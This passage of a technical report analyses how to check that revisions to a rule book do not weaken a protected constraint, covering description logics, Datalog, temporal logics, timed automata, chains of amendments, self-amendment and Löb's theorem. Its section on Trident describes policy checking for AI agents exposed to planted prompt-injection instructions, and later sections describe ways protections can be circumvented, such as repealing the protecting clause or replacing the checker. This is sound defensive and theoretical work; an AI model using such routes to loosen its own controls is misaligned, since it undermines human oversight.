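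These are worst cases, and small deletions can be easier to check. When the vocabulary consists of all the terms in T₁, the running time is exponential in the size of T₁ and doubly exponential only in the size of T₂. Checking the deletion of a few lines from a large rule book then takes little more time than ordinary reasoning about the rule book. With a narrower vocabulary, this advantage disappears, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even if T₂ is a single statement that one concept applies to everything.

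### More and less expressive logics

The verdict also depends on what the logic can express. Suppose the hospital replaces "a doctor and a lawyer must approve every release, and nobody may act as both" with "somebody must approve every release". It wants to protect the number of people who approve, whatever their professions, so Σ contains only "release" and "approved by". The old rules required two people and the new one requires only one. But ALC can't express how many people approve a release, so no ALC statement over this vocabulary distinguishes the old rules from the new one, and a checker that uses ALC accepts the revision.

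Lutz, Walther and Wolter, in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (2007), give a similar example about a university course with two subjects. They study ALCQI, which adds counting and the ability to follow a relation backwards. ALCQI can express the lost consequence, "every release has at least two approvers", so the checker finds it. Deciding conservative extensions is still 2EXPTIME-complete in ALCQI. But it becomes undecidable in ALCQIO, which can also refer to particular individuals by name, as in "the recipient is Dr Adams". It is also undecidable in OWL DL, a version of the standard web language for such theories, because OWL DL contains ALCQIO.

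A test could avoid depending on the logic by comparing situations instead of sentences. For each situation that the new rules allow, it would check whether the helper terms could apply in some way that also satisfies the old rules. With a single approver they can't, because nobody may act as both doctor and lawyer. This version is closest to comparing violation sets, but Lutz and colleagues proved that it is undecidable even in ALC.

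EL is a less expressive logic that keeps only "and" and "has at least one". It can't express "not staff", so it can't state the hospital's rule, but it suits large systems of definitions such as SNOMED CT, a medical terminology with about half a million concepts that a rule on psychiatric records might rely on. Lutz and Wolter's *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL* shows that checking ordinary entailment in EL takes polynomial time, while deciding whether an extension is conservative is EXPTIME-complete. The shortest counterexample can be doubly exponential in size. In one of the paper's examples, the helper terms act as a binary counter. With five bits, the shortest lost consequence describes a tree with 31 levels of branching and over two billion leaves, although a program can store it compactly because the branches are identical.

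The table combines these results with others that Schneider and Jung and Knorr report. NEXPTIME is like NP, but with exponential instead of polynomial time, and 3EXPTIME is one exponential above 2EXPTIME.

| Logic | Ordinary entailment | Conservative extension |
|---|---|---|
| EL, definitions without circles | P | P |
| EL | P | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| ALCQI (adds counting and backward relations) | EXPTIME | 2EXPTIME-complete |
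| ALCO (ALC plus named individuals) | decidable | at least as hard as 3EXPTIME |
| ALCQIO (all of these) | NEXPTIME | undecidable |

Horn description logics don't allow conclusions of the form "A or B", which often makes reasoning easier but doesn't help much here. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Conservative Extensions in Horn Description Logics with Inverse Roles* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for a range of Horn logics that can follow relations backwards. Their result also covers new versions that don't contain the old one, which is the case for most revisions. The running time is doubly exponential only in the size of the old theory, so a short protected constraint keeps it down even if the rest of the rule book is long.

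Drafters can avoid most of this difficulty by giving every helper term in the old constraint a complete, non-circular definition. Substituting those definitions restates the constraint in basic terms, so the checker only has to do an ordinary entailment check of whether the new rules entail that statement. The hard cases arise when the rules restrict a helper term without defining it, as with "doctor" and "lawyer" above.

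Another approach is to "forget" the helper terms. A program computes a theory that uses only words from Σ and has the same consequences in Σ as T_old, then checks whether T_new entails it. Jung and Knorr report that for EL and ALC this theory can be triply exponential in size, and that sometimes none exists. Suppose auditors are senior, and every senior person reports to a senior person. Without the word "senior", the rules imply that each auditor reports to someone, who reports to someone, and so on. No finite ALC theory expresses exactly this endless series. Tools such as LETHE and FAME handle many such cases by adding an operator for endless repetition or keeping a few auxiliary terms, and they can produce results for large, realistic theories despite the worst-case bounds.

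### Recursive definitions

A definition that refers to itself can't be removed by substitution, because the term comes back each time. Suppose the hospital allows releases without consent only to trusted people. At first, a person is trusted if the director vouches for them. An amendment adds that a person is also trusted if any trusted person vouches for them. In Datalog, a database language that allows such definitions, the new version is

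trusted(y) ← director(x), vouches(x, y)
trusted(y) ← trusted(x), vouches(x, y)

If the director vouches for Ana and Ana vouches for Ben, Ben is trusted only under the new definition. Releasing a record to Ben without consent is therefore a counterexample.

To compare two definitions in general, a checker has to solve the containment problem, which is to decide whether every answer to one query is also an answer to another in every possible database. The term's polarity determines which definition must contain the other. Widening "trusted" weakens the rule, so everybody trusted under the new definition must also be trusted under the old one. Narrowing "record" weakens it, so everything that counted as a record under the old definition must still count under the new one.

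Containment is undecidable for Datalog as a whole, a result that goes back to work by Shmueli (1993). Recursive definitions can imitate grammars that generate strings of symbols, and no algorithm can always tell whether one such grammar generates everything that another does. But Bourhis, Krötzsch and Rudolph (2014), in *Query Containment for Highly Expressive Datalog Fragments*, list several decidable cases that are useful for checking rules:

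- The first query is recursive and the second isn't. Containment is 2EXPTIME-complete if the second query is a plain list of alternatives, and 3EXPTIME-complete if it uses intermediate definitions, which can make it much shorter.
- Both queries are monadic, meaning that each defined term applies to one thing at a time. Containment is then 2EXPTIME-complete.
- Both queries are guarded, meaning that whenever a rule defines a relation between several things, a single database entry already links them. This is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

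The definition of "trusted" is monadic, since it applies to one person at a time. The definition "Two people have the same rank if their supervisors have the same rank" is neither monadic nor guarded, because it links pairs of people who may not appear together in any database entry.

For "trusted", the new definition comes first in the comparison and the old one second. The checker can decide the question as long as the old definition isn't recursive, no matter how complicated the recursion in the new one is. For a term like "record", the order is reversed, so only the old definition can be recursive.

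Plain Datalog has no "not". *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012) shows that containment remains 2EXPTIME-complete if "not" may be applied only to things that a positive condition already links. For example, "the recipient named on this request is not staff" is allowed because the request already identifies the recipient.

### Freezing the definitions

The hospital could prevent weakening by redefinition if it protected the definitions together with the constraint. The constraint would then refer to "staff, as defined on 1 March", so later amendments to the definition would not affect who can receive records. Other rules could still use the word in a newer sense. The protection has to cover every definition that "staff" depends on. If "staff" means employees and another clause defines "employee", a drafter could otherwise change who counts as staff by editing that clause.

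Frozen definitions become outdated. Boella and colleagues observe that the world changes after the legislator writes a norm, and so do the concepts people use to describe it. They mention existing laws on privacy and intellectual property, and innovations in healthcare. Suppose the hospital moves its nurses to a staffing company that it owns. Under the frozen definition the nurses are no longer staff, so they can't see a patient's record without her consent, and the wards can't function. The rule's wording and definitions haven't changed, but it now obstructs work it was never meant to affect.

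Freezing a definition can also leave a rule too narrow. If "record" meant "paper file or database entry" on 1 March, the rule doesn't cover audio recordings of consultations that the hospital starts to make in June. Comparing the old and new rules shows no weakening, since neither covers the recordings. But patients now have private information that the rule doesn't protect.

A compromise is to allow only changes of definition that can't weaken the rule. The hospital could let anyone with authority over definitions widen "record" or narrow "staff" and "consent", but not the reverse. It could then add audio recordings at once. Restoring the nurses' access would be harder because it means widening "staff", which weakens the frozen constraint by the definition used here. The hospital would have to propose that change openly under whatever procedure it has for changing the protection itself.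 One-way changes also accumulate, so the rule may slowly become stricter than anyone intended.

### Terms that refer to outside lists

Even a frozen definition can change in effect if it refers to a list. Suppose "staff" means "the people on the personnel register". Anyone who can edit the register can add a contractor called Ben, and the clerk may then give him records without consent. The edit doesn't amend a rule or a definition, so nobody asks the checker to review it.

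It helps to compare rules for every possible content of the register, as Jung and colleagues do for data sets in general. In one of their examples, every doctoral student has an adviser who is a professor, and nobody has more than one adviser. If the data list Mary as the adviser of John, a doctoral student, then Mary must be a professor. That conclusion no longer follows if the limit of one adviser is removed, but a checker that looked only at an empty data set would find no difference. Comparing all possible contents can show that an amendment doesn't weaken the rule whatever the register contains, but it doesn't protect against edits to the register itself.

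The hospital has three ways to deal with the edits, each with a drawback:

- It could freeze a copy of the register. New nurses would then have no access, while people who had left would keep theirs.
- It could treat each edit as a revision and send it to the checker. Every new employee widens "staff", so the checker would flag every appointment.
- It could protect a second norm, "enter only people whom the hospital employs". This allows ordinary appointments, but it depends on the editors' obedience.

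The second norm makes it possible to work out exactly what the release rule guarantees. The rule allows a release only if the recipient is on the register or the patient has consented, and only employees may be on the register. Replacing "on the register" with "employed" gives "release a record only to an employee or with consent". Jung and Knorr describe this step as Ackermann's lemma, which shows that the new statement keeps every consequence of the two norms that doesn't mention the register. The new statement holds as long as everybody obeys both norms. If an editor wrongly adds Ben to the register and a clerk then sends him a record, the editor has broken a rule but the clerk may have done nothing wrong.

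The hospital can't impose such a norm on people outside it. If "doctor" means anyone on a national medical register, the hospital's rule is only as strong as the procedures of the body that keeps the register. If the list is a public web page that anyone can edit, an outsider can add his own name and ask for a record, and no hospital rule forbids either step. The hospital could keep a dated copy of the list and review changes before adopting them. Which changes need review depends on polarity. When a longer list weakens the rule, as with doctors who may receive records, the hospital has to review additions but can accept removals at once. For a list of patients whose records need extra protection, it has to review removals, because a shorter list weakens the rule.

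## Rules about sequences of events and time

So far, this report has treated consent as a box on the hospital's request form. Consent is also an event, and a patient who signs on Friday had not consented to a release the previous Monday. "No release before consent" is a rule about the order of events, so a checker has to compare the sequences of events that the old and new rules allow.

### Order as a formula

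Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common language for such rules. Its formulas describe a trace, here an infinite sequence of moments with the statements true at each one. Besides "not", "and" and "or", it has four main operators:

- X p: p is true at the next moment.
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p: p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q: q is true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that.

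Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, give a formula for computer processes that may enter a protected part of a program only after trying to. The hospital's rule has the same shape. If r means that a clerk releases a patient's record and c means that the patient consents, the rule is

(¬r U c) ∨ G ¬r

The first half of the formula forbids releasing a record until the patient consents. The second half covers patients who never consent and whose records are never released. Without it, the rule would require every patient to consent eventually. The formula covers a single record. A rule about any number of patients at once needs a first-order logic, which is harder to check.

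### One search instead of two rules

A revision is harmless if every trace that satisfies the new rule also satisfies the old one. The checker therefore only needs to determine whether any trace satisfies the new rule and breaks the old one.

Suppose the hospital changes the rule to "every release has a consent at some time", or F r → F c, so that clerks can collect signatures after the release. A breach of the old rule is a release before any consent has arrived, or ¬c U (r ∧ ¬c). The checker looks for a trace that satisfies both formulas.

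The standard method uses Büchi automata, finite machines that read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if it has a run on that trace that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The method has five steps:

1. Build an automaton that accepts the traces satisfying the new rule.
2. Build another that accepts the traces breaking the old rule.
3. Run the two side by side on the same events, so that each state of the combination is a pair of states.
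4. Look for a loop, reachable from the start, on which both automata pass through an accepting state.
5. If there is one, report the route to the loop, followed by the loop repeated forever, as a counterexample. Otherwise answer "not weaker".

Only three pairs in the combination matter for the hospital's amendment. If consent comes first, nothing later can break the old rule, so the second automaton has no run left.

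| Events so far | New rule satisfied if nothing else happens? | Old rule broken? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no |
| release | no | yes |
| release, then consent | yes | yes |

The trace can stay forever in the last row, where both answers are "yes". The counterexample is a release on Monday, a consent on Friday and nothing afterwards. Swapping the two rules gives no counterexample, because a consent before the release is also a consent at some time. The new rule is therefore strictly weaker than the old one.

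### What the search costs

According to Esparza and colleagues, the automaton for a formula with n different subformulas may need exponentially many states, though n × 2ⁿ are enough. For n = 10, that is 10,240 states. But Vardi notes in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification* that a checker can search a Büchi automaton using memory proportional to the square of the logarithm of its size. That logarithm grows only polynomially with n, so a checker that generates states only as it needs them uses polynomial memory.

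This puts the comparison in PSPACE, and a fundamentally more efficient method is unlikely. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) cites a 1985 proof that deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete. Comparing two rules is equally hard, because a new rule entails a contradiction exactly when no trace satisfies it.

Many real records end, for instance when the patient leaves and the hospital closes her file. *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2014) deals with LTL on finite traces. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, but the checker can use more efficient algorithms because it can look for a finite trace instead of a loop. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that the problem becomes NP-complete if the trace length is bounded. A SAT solver can then look for a counterexample of, say, at most 30 steps. If it finds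 none and longer traces are possible, the right verdict is "unknown".

Whether traces are finite or infinite can change the verdict. For example, a hospital that runs forever can obey both "hold an audit" and "after every audit, hold another". No finite trace can satisfy both norms, because no audit follows the last one. The norms are therefore contradictory on finite traces, and without the separate satisfiability test, they could replace any constraint.

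### Rules about what remains possible

The rule "A patient must always be able to withdraw her consent" requires that she have the option, whether or not she uses it. If she never withdraws, the trace of events doesn't show whether she could have. The rule covers a tree of possible futures, so a counterexample must also be a tree.

Branching-time logics describe such trees. In CTL, every temporal operator is paired with a path quantifier, either "on all paths" or "on some path". The rule on withdrawal requires that, from every moment on every path, there is some path on which the patient later withdraws. CTL∗ lets a drafter combine temporal operators and path quantifiers freely, and any property of all paths that can be written in LTL can also be written in CTL∗.

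The amount of computation needed also depends on which traces or trees the check covers. It can cover all that are logically possible, or only those a given system can produce. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out that checking a formula against all traces is the same as checking it against a "complete" system that generates every trace.

| Logic | Comparing two rules over everything possible | Checking one given system |
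|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete | linear time |
| CTL∗ | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

*A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* describes an algorithm for a given system whose running time is exponential only in the length of the formula and linear in the size of the system. Short rules about a large system can therefore be manageable, although the two tasks look equally hard in the LTL row.

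If the hospital's software shows the release button only after someone has entered the patient's consent, no trace of that system has a release before consent. A check of only those traces would therefore pass the amendment allowing late signatures, so regimentation can hide a weakened rule. A comparison over all traces would have caught the change, but it would also raise some false alarms.

With branching-time rules, the checker can establish whether a given system obeys the new rule while breaking the old one, but the result doesn't apply to a different system that the hospital buys next year.

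### Breaches that no record can show

The amendment on late signatures also means that an auditor who finds a release without an earlier consent no longer has proof of a breach. She has to wait, because the patient may still sign next week or in ten years.

The old rule is a safety property, which means that every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can fix. The new rule is a liveness property, so every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) bases the classification on whether a finite beginning of a trace can falsify the property. Many rules are neither, but every rule about infinite traces is a safety property and a liveness property combined.

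Replacing "answer every request within ten days" with "answer every request eventually" weakens the rule, because an answer on day 12 breaks only the old version. The new version still forbids leaving a request unanswered forever, but no finite record can show that this has happened, since an answer tomorrow would satisfy the rule.

A revision that passes the comparison can't cause this loss when the protected constraint is a safety property. If a record shows a breach of the old constraint, every continuation of that record breaks the constraint too. Because the revision passed, anything that breaks the old constraint also breaks the new rules, including all of these continuations. The same record therefore shows a breach of the new rules.

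Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a duty to respond within a certain time behaves much like a safety property, although a duty to respond eventually is a standard example of liveness. Time keeps moving, so a missed deadline shows up in a finite part of the trace. Mathematically, though, a trace could contain events on day 5, day 7½, day 8¾ and so on, halving the remaining time at each step and never reaching the deadline on day 10. The request would stay unanswered, yet no finite part of the trace would show a missed deadline. The hospital can ignore such traces, but a checker has to exclude them explicitly.

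Closing the file also helps, because on a finite trace "eventually" means "before the trace ends". Any request still unanswered when the file closes is therefore a breach. This protects patients only if another rule specifies when the hospital must close the file.

### Clock time

LTL can express "within ten days" by nesting X, the "next moment" operator, ten times if each moment stands for one day. If each moment stands for one minute, the formula needs 14,400 nested X's. If events can happen at any instant, no fixed time step is fine enough to represent them exactly.

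Alur and Dill's *A theory of timed automata* adds clocks to automata instead. A clock runs continuously, and a transition can reset it or compare it with a constant. For the ten-day rule, a request resets the clock, and an answer complies if the clock shows at most 10.

A revision passes if the automaton for the old constraint accepts every timed trace that the automaton for the new rules accepts. This is the inclusion problem, which Alur and Dill proved undecidable in general. The method for LTL needed an automaton for breaches of the old constraint, and a timed constraint may not have one.

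A timed automaton needs only one clock to recognise compliance with the rule "at some point, hold two fire drills exactly 24 hours apart", because a trace complies if starting the clock at some drill leads to a match. To recognise a breach, where no two drills are exactly 24 hours apart, an automaton would have to keep the time of every drill in the past 24 hours. That period can contain any number of drills, so no fixed number of clocks is enough. Exact distances also make it possible to copy information from one stretch of a timed trace to the next, so a trace can encode the whole run of an arbitrary computer program. An algorithm for inclusion would therefore solve the halting problem.

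Several restrictions make the comparison decidable. Most apply only to the old constraint. This suits a protected constraint, because its drafters can write it once in a checkable form, and later amendments can still use any timed automaton.

**Deterministic automata.** A timed automaton is deterministic if it has at most one run on each trace. The checker can then recognise breaches by adding a state for traces on which the run would otherwise stop, and reversing the automaton's condition for acceptance. Alur and Dill showed that inclusion is PSPACE-complete if the old constraint is deterministic. The ten-day rule qualifies, with a clock that measures how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting. The fire-drill rule doesn't, because nothing at the first drill shows whether it is the one to time. According to *Determinisability of one-clock timed automata* (2020), no algorithm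 can always tell whether a timed automaton has a deterministic equivalent, even if the automaton has only one clock. Drafters should therefore aim for a deterministic constraint from the start.

**One clock.** The fire-drill rule can still be checked on finite traces. In *On the Language Inclusion Problem for Timed Automata*, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that inclusion is decidable for finite traces if the old constraint uses a single clock. Their algorithm tracks one state of the new automaton together with every state the old one could be in after the same events. It reports a counterexample if the new automaton's state is accepting and none of the old one's possible states are.

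There are infinitely many such combinations, so the search needs a way to stop. Ouaknine and Worrell encode each combination as a word and use Higman's lemma, which implies that any infinite list of words includes one that contains all the letters of an earlier word in the same order, as HIGHMOUNTAIN contains HIGMAN. The algorithm can skip the larger combination, because if a failure is reachable from it, one is also reachable from the smaller combination.

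The worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. With two clocks the problem is undecidable, and on infinite traces it is undecidable even with one, as *Undecidable Problems About Timed Automata* (2007) reports. A list of one-clock norms can still be checked, since the checker can take them one at a time. The one-clock restriction excludes a single norm that has to measure two overlapping intervals, such as "at least one inspection must come nine to ten days after an audit and one to two days after a sampling".

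*The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, defines MITL, a logic that attaches time intervals to the operators of LTL but forbids intervals consisting of a single point. MITL can express "answer every request within ten days" but not "send a reminder exactly five days after the request". A drafter can approximate an exact time as closely as she likes, for example with "between 4.9 and 5.1 days". The negation of an MITL rule is also an MITL rule, so the checker can search for a breach directly. This search problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take an exponential amount of memory. If every interval starts at zero or has no upper end, as in "within ten days" or "after at least two days", the problem is in PSPACE, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

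The checker can also look only at traces up to a fixed duration, with no limit on the number of events. Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Towards a Theory of Time-Bounded Verification*, report that inclusion then becomes decidable for all timed automata, though checking it can take up to doubly exponential memory. They argue that many systems run for a limited time anyway, such as flight software that restarts after each flight. A time limit would suit a constitution poorly, because the checker would miss a weakening that takes effect after the limit.

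| Restriction | Complexity | What the drafter gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Old constraint deterministic | PSPACE-complete | rules where only later events show which event to time |
| Old constraint with one clock, finite traces | decidable, extremely slow at worst | norms that measure overlapping intervals; endless traces |
| Old and new rules in MITL | EXPSPACE-complete | exact time distances |
| Traces up to a fixed duration | 2EXPSPACE-complete | any assurance about later events |

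Rounding the times is another option. *On the Distance between Timed Automata* (2019) replaces each automaton with a deterministic one that differs from it by at most a sixth of a time unit at each event. Inclusion is decidable for the replacements. But passing the inclusion check guarantees only that the old constraint allows each trace of the new rules or comes arbitrarily close to allowing it. If an amendment changed "in less than ten days" to "in at most ten days", a pass wouldn't rule out an answer after exactly ten days, which only the new rule allows.

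### A checker that walks through pairs of states

Designers may also keep a rich rule language and accept that the checker will sometimes refuse a harmless revision. *Trident* (2026) takes this approach for AI agents that read emails and web pages where an attacker may have planted instructions. Its policies restrict which tools an agent can call, in what order and how often. An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks. For each task, a language model writes a narrower "ceiling" and an even narrower initial policy.

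Before the agent reads anything untrusted, an ordinary program checks that the ceiling allows only sequences of calls that the root policy allows, and that the initial policy allows only sequences that the ceiling allows. It also compares the individual calls that each policy permits, regardless of order. Amendments that the user asks for during the task must also stay within the root policy. In each comparison, the outer policy corresponds to the old constraint and the inner policy to the new rules.

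Each policy is a finite automaton. A transition names a tool and has a guard, a condition on the details of the call, such as "the amount is at most $5,000". The automaton can save a value in a register and use it in a later guard. A policy P allows a set L(P) of finite call sequences, and the checker tries to establish that L(P) ⊆ L(Q), where P is the inner policy and Q the outer one:

1. Start with the pair of initial states.
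2. At each pair (p, q), take every transition e that leaves p. Find the transitions f₁, ..., fₖ that leave q and name the same tool.
3. Ask a solver whether guard(e) implies "guard(f₁) or ... or guard(fₖ)" for all possible details of the call and all values of the registers. If k = 0, the implication holds only if no call can satisfy guard(e).
4. Whenever a call could satisfy both guard(e) and one of the guards guard(fᵢ), add the pair of states that the two transitions lead to.
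5. Issue a certificate once every pair has passed.

If an implication fails, the checker returns a counterexample, and the language model gets a limited number of attempts to repair its policy. If the solver times out or returns "unknown", there is no certificate.

In *Trident*'s main example, the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer, and the user asks the agent to deal with it. Checking the initial policy against the ceiling takes three pairs. At the first pair, both policies let the agent read Jane's email, and both save the sender in a register. At the second, both allow a reply to the saved sender. The ceiling also allows a payment, which is fine because the initial policy may be stricter than the ceiling. At the third, the initial policy allows nothing more, so the check ends.

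The lemma behind the checker has two parts: the check always terminates, and a certificate guarantees that L(P) ⊆ L(Q). It terminates because there are finitely many pairs and transitions, and each call to the solver has a resource limit. The proof of the second part is by induction on the number of calls:

- Before the first call, the policies are at the initial pair, and any registers they share hold the same values.
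- Suppose that after some number of calls they are at a pair that the checker has visited, with equal shared registers. If P allows the next call by a transition e, the call satisfies guard(e). The implication held for all values, so it holds for the actual ones, and Q allows the call by some transition f.
- Both guards were true of this call, so the checker has also visited the pair that e and f lead to. The shared registers either keep their values or take the same new value, and the argument repeats.

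The proof requires that a call match at most one transition in any state, a restriction much like determinism in timed automata. Otherwise Q could respond to a call in several ways, and the proof would have to show that Q took one that also allowed the later calls. The lemma also assumes that the solver is right whenever it reports that no counterexample exists.

The checker can reject a policy that is in fact contained because of how it handles shared registers. It treats two registers as one only if both policies always fill them from the same source. Suppose the outer policy lets the agent read mail from any colleague, saves the address given in the call, and allows a reply only to that address. The inner policy lets the agent read mail only from Jane and writes her address into its register as fixed text. After any call that the inner policy allows, both registers hold the same address,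 so the outer policy allows every sequence that the inner one does. But one value comes from the call and the other from the policy's own text, so the binding check fails and the checker issues no certificate. If the drafter changes the inner policy to save the address from the call as well, it allows exactly the same sequences and passes the binding check.

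## Series of changes, and changes to the protection itself

So far the checker has compared one old norm set with one new one. But rule books change many times, and each revision that passes becomes the starting point for the next. If every revision passes the whole-set test against its predecessor, the last version also passes against the first. To prove this, let V₀, V₁, ..., Vₙ be the violation sets of the successive versions, all for the same model M of what can happen:

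1. Each check establishes that Vₖ ⊆ Vₖ₊₁, so V₀ ⊆ V₁ ⊆ ... ⊆ Vₙ.
2. Any case in V₀ is therefore also in V₁, in V₂ and so on up to Vₙ, so V₀ ⊆ Vₙ.

Mathematicians call a relation with this property transitive. Entailment is also transitive. Progent, an access-control system for AI agents, uses such a chain, in which each policy narrows the one before it.

### How a chain of passes can lose the constraint

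Results of the protected-part test for single changes don't combine as easily into a result for a series, because the test compares the protected constraint alone with the whole new norm set. Suppose the hospital again has one protected rule and two ordinary ones, on contractors and outsiders.

1. An amendment limits the protected rule to medical records. It passes because, as before, the ordinary rules still cover the bills.
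2. Another amendment deletes the ordinary rules. The checker now uses the protected rule in its current form, which forbids only 6 and 10. The new rule book still forbids both, so this amendment passes as well.

Anyone can now obtain a patient's bills without her consent. The checker would have stopped the deletion if it had kept using the original version of the protected rule.

Small losses can also add up over a series of revisions. Suppose reviewers pass any revision that allows at most 1% of the cases its predecessor ruled out. After 69 revisions, less than half of the original violation set may be left, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.4998. Hope, the Ouroboros agent that makes nearly seven commits a day, could make 69 revisions in about ten days.

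Reviewers may also accept incomparable changes because each seems a fair trade. The table shows two trades in a row.

| Version | Release forbidden on |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Stricter about medical records, billing records free to everyone | 2, 6, 9, 10 |
| Consent needed for contractors, and for outsiders who want medical records | 6, 8, 10 |

Each version rules out something the previous one allowed. But the last version is the original rule without request 12, so the hospital has weakened its rule and gained nothing.

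The proof also requires M and the definitions to stay the same throughout. For example, the exemption for contractors' billing requests passed only because contractors had no way to make them, and it became a weakening when the hospital opened its website. A harmless rewording proposed after that also passes, because the version it replaces already contains the exemption. A checker that compares each version only with its predecessor will therefore never find the loss. The same happens if "staff" changes its meaning between two checks and the checker reads both versions with the new meaning.

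### Comparing with the predecessor or with the original

A checker can avoid these failures by keeping the original constraint and definitions and comparing every new version with them. It still needs an up-to-date M, and any tolerance has to limit the total loss since the original.

Comparing with the original also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a checker mistakenly passes a weakening and compares the next revision only with its predecessor, the weakened version becomes the new standard. A checker that compares with the original can still catch the loss at any later revision. It may then block a harmless revision because of a loss that an earlier one caused, so comparing each revision with its predecessor is still useful for finding which one was responsible.

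The hospital also has more freedom if changes are tested against the original constraint. If it adopts "release to staff only" and later wants its old rule back, this test allows the return, while the whole-set test against the predecessor blocks it.

However, the original becomes harder to apply as the rules diverge from it. If the new rules use the term "badge holders", somebody has to work out which badge holders count as "staff" in the original sense. Somebody also has to store the original where the people who propose revisions can't edit it.

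### Amending the protection first

Suppose the hospital's rule book contains the clause "no amendment may weaken the release rule". The board can get around it in two steps:

1. It repeals the clause. Release on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12 still breaks the release rule, so a checker that looks only at releases answers "not weaker".
2. It deletes the release rule, which no clause now forbids.

Germany's eternity clause doesn't list itself among the things it protects, so on a literal reading legislators there could also repeal the clause first and then change what it protects. A less obvious first step would be to change who sits on the board or what counts as an amendment.

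The remedy is to apply the protected-part test to the protecting clause as well. That clause's violation set consists of amendments rather than releases, so M has to include the board's actions. A path on which the board deletes the release rule violates the old clause but nothing in the rule book after the clause is repealed, so it is a counterexample, and the checker stops the repeal. The hospital can write "no amendment may weaken the release rule or this clause", which avoids an endless series of clauses, each protecting the one before.

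### Ross's puzzle of self-amendment

Alf Ross, whose example of the unposted letter came up earlier, doubted that a rule can authorise its own amendment at all. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out the argument. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it. By that majority, the states replace this clause with one that requires only two thirds. Ross treated legal change as a deduction:

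1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three quarters of the states have ratified the new clause.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the states ratify it.

When an amending clause is used to replace itself, the old clause is the first premise and the new clause is the conclusion. The two contradict each other, for instance about whether an amendment is valid if 70% of the states ratify it. A deduction from consistent premises can't validly reach a conclusion that contradicts one of them. So if new law has to follow validly from old law, an amending clause can't authorise its own replacement, and if it is also the highest clause in the system, nobody can change it.

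The natural objection is that the two clauses are never in force at the same time. Ross could reply that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so both must appear in the same deduction. Suber writes in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that Ross's own solution was an invisible, unchangeable amendment clause that requires people to obey the existing authority until it names a successor.

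In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) accepts that self-amendment may well be a contradiction but denies that this makes it unlawful. In his view, law is what a society accepts as law, and societies accept self-amendment. It has occurred in 47 of the 50 American states, and no court has struck it down. Suber concludes that "law can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability". He argues that even a clause that prohibits its own amendment can be amended, and that courts typically approve the change.

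Ross also thought that self-referring sentences have no meaning, which would count against the hospital's self-protecting clause. Suber sides with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who replied that a clause such as "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" is meaningful because it refers to things besides itself.

If Suber is right, a self-protecting clause in a constitution is a serious obstacle to change but no guarantee against it. His argument relies on what people accept, so it doesn't carry over directly to software. A program applies whichever clause is in its files, whether or not anyone accepts it. It doesn't have to deduce the new clause from the old one, since it can apply the stored clause to a proposal and store the result. But anyone with enough access to the machine can replace the files.

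### Replacing the checker

A person who can't amend the constraint or the protecting clause may still be able to replace the checker. If the new checker passes everything, the constraint is no longer protected, even though no rule has changed. Replacing the checker therefore needs its own review.

One cautious test allows a new checker only if it passes nothing the old one would have stopped. This preserves soundness but excludes most improvements, since a more complete checker passes harmless revisions on which the old one returned "unknown". The hospital instead needs evidence that the new checker is sound.

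For simple yes-or-no rules, a programmer can use ordinary mathematics to prove that a program for comparing them answers correctly on every input. This is harder when the new checker passes a revision whenever it finds a proof, in some general mathematical system, that the revision is harmless. The old checker would then have to establish that whatever the new one proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts approving a single judgement with approving a successor, which requires an agent to vouch for every judgement the successor might make.

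Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way. Take a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □p for "the system can prove p". The theorem states that if the system proves □p → p, then it proves p. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes why this is surprising. "If I can prove p, then p is true" looks like a modest expression of self-trust, but a system can prove it only when it can prove p anyway. The proof goes as follows:

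1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "□L → p". Gödel's technique for building self-referring sentences makes this possible.
2. If the system proves L, it proves □L → p. It also proves □L, because it can verify its own proofs, and so it proves p. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □p.
3. Now suppose that the system also proves □p → p. Combined with step 2, this gives □L → p, which is equivalent to L. The system has therefore proved L.
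4. Having proved L, it also proves □L. From □L and □L → p, it proves p.

Suppose revision 17 weakens the constraint. A system that proves only true statements then can't prove that revision 17 doesn't weaken the constraint. By Löb's theorem, it also can't prove the statement "if this system can prove that revision 17 doesn't weaken the constraint, then revision 17 doesn't weaken it."

The theorem also limits what the old checker can prove about a new one. Suppose the new checker's system can prove everything that the old one's can, and that the old system can prove this. If the old system proved that all the new system's theorems are true, it would also prove that its own theorems are true. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every statement and so be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove this only about a weaker successor, and a long series of replacements would end with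 a checker that can prove very little.

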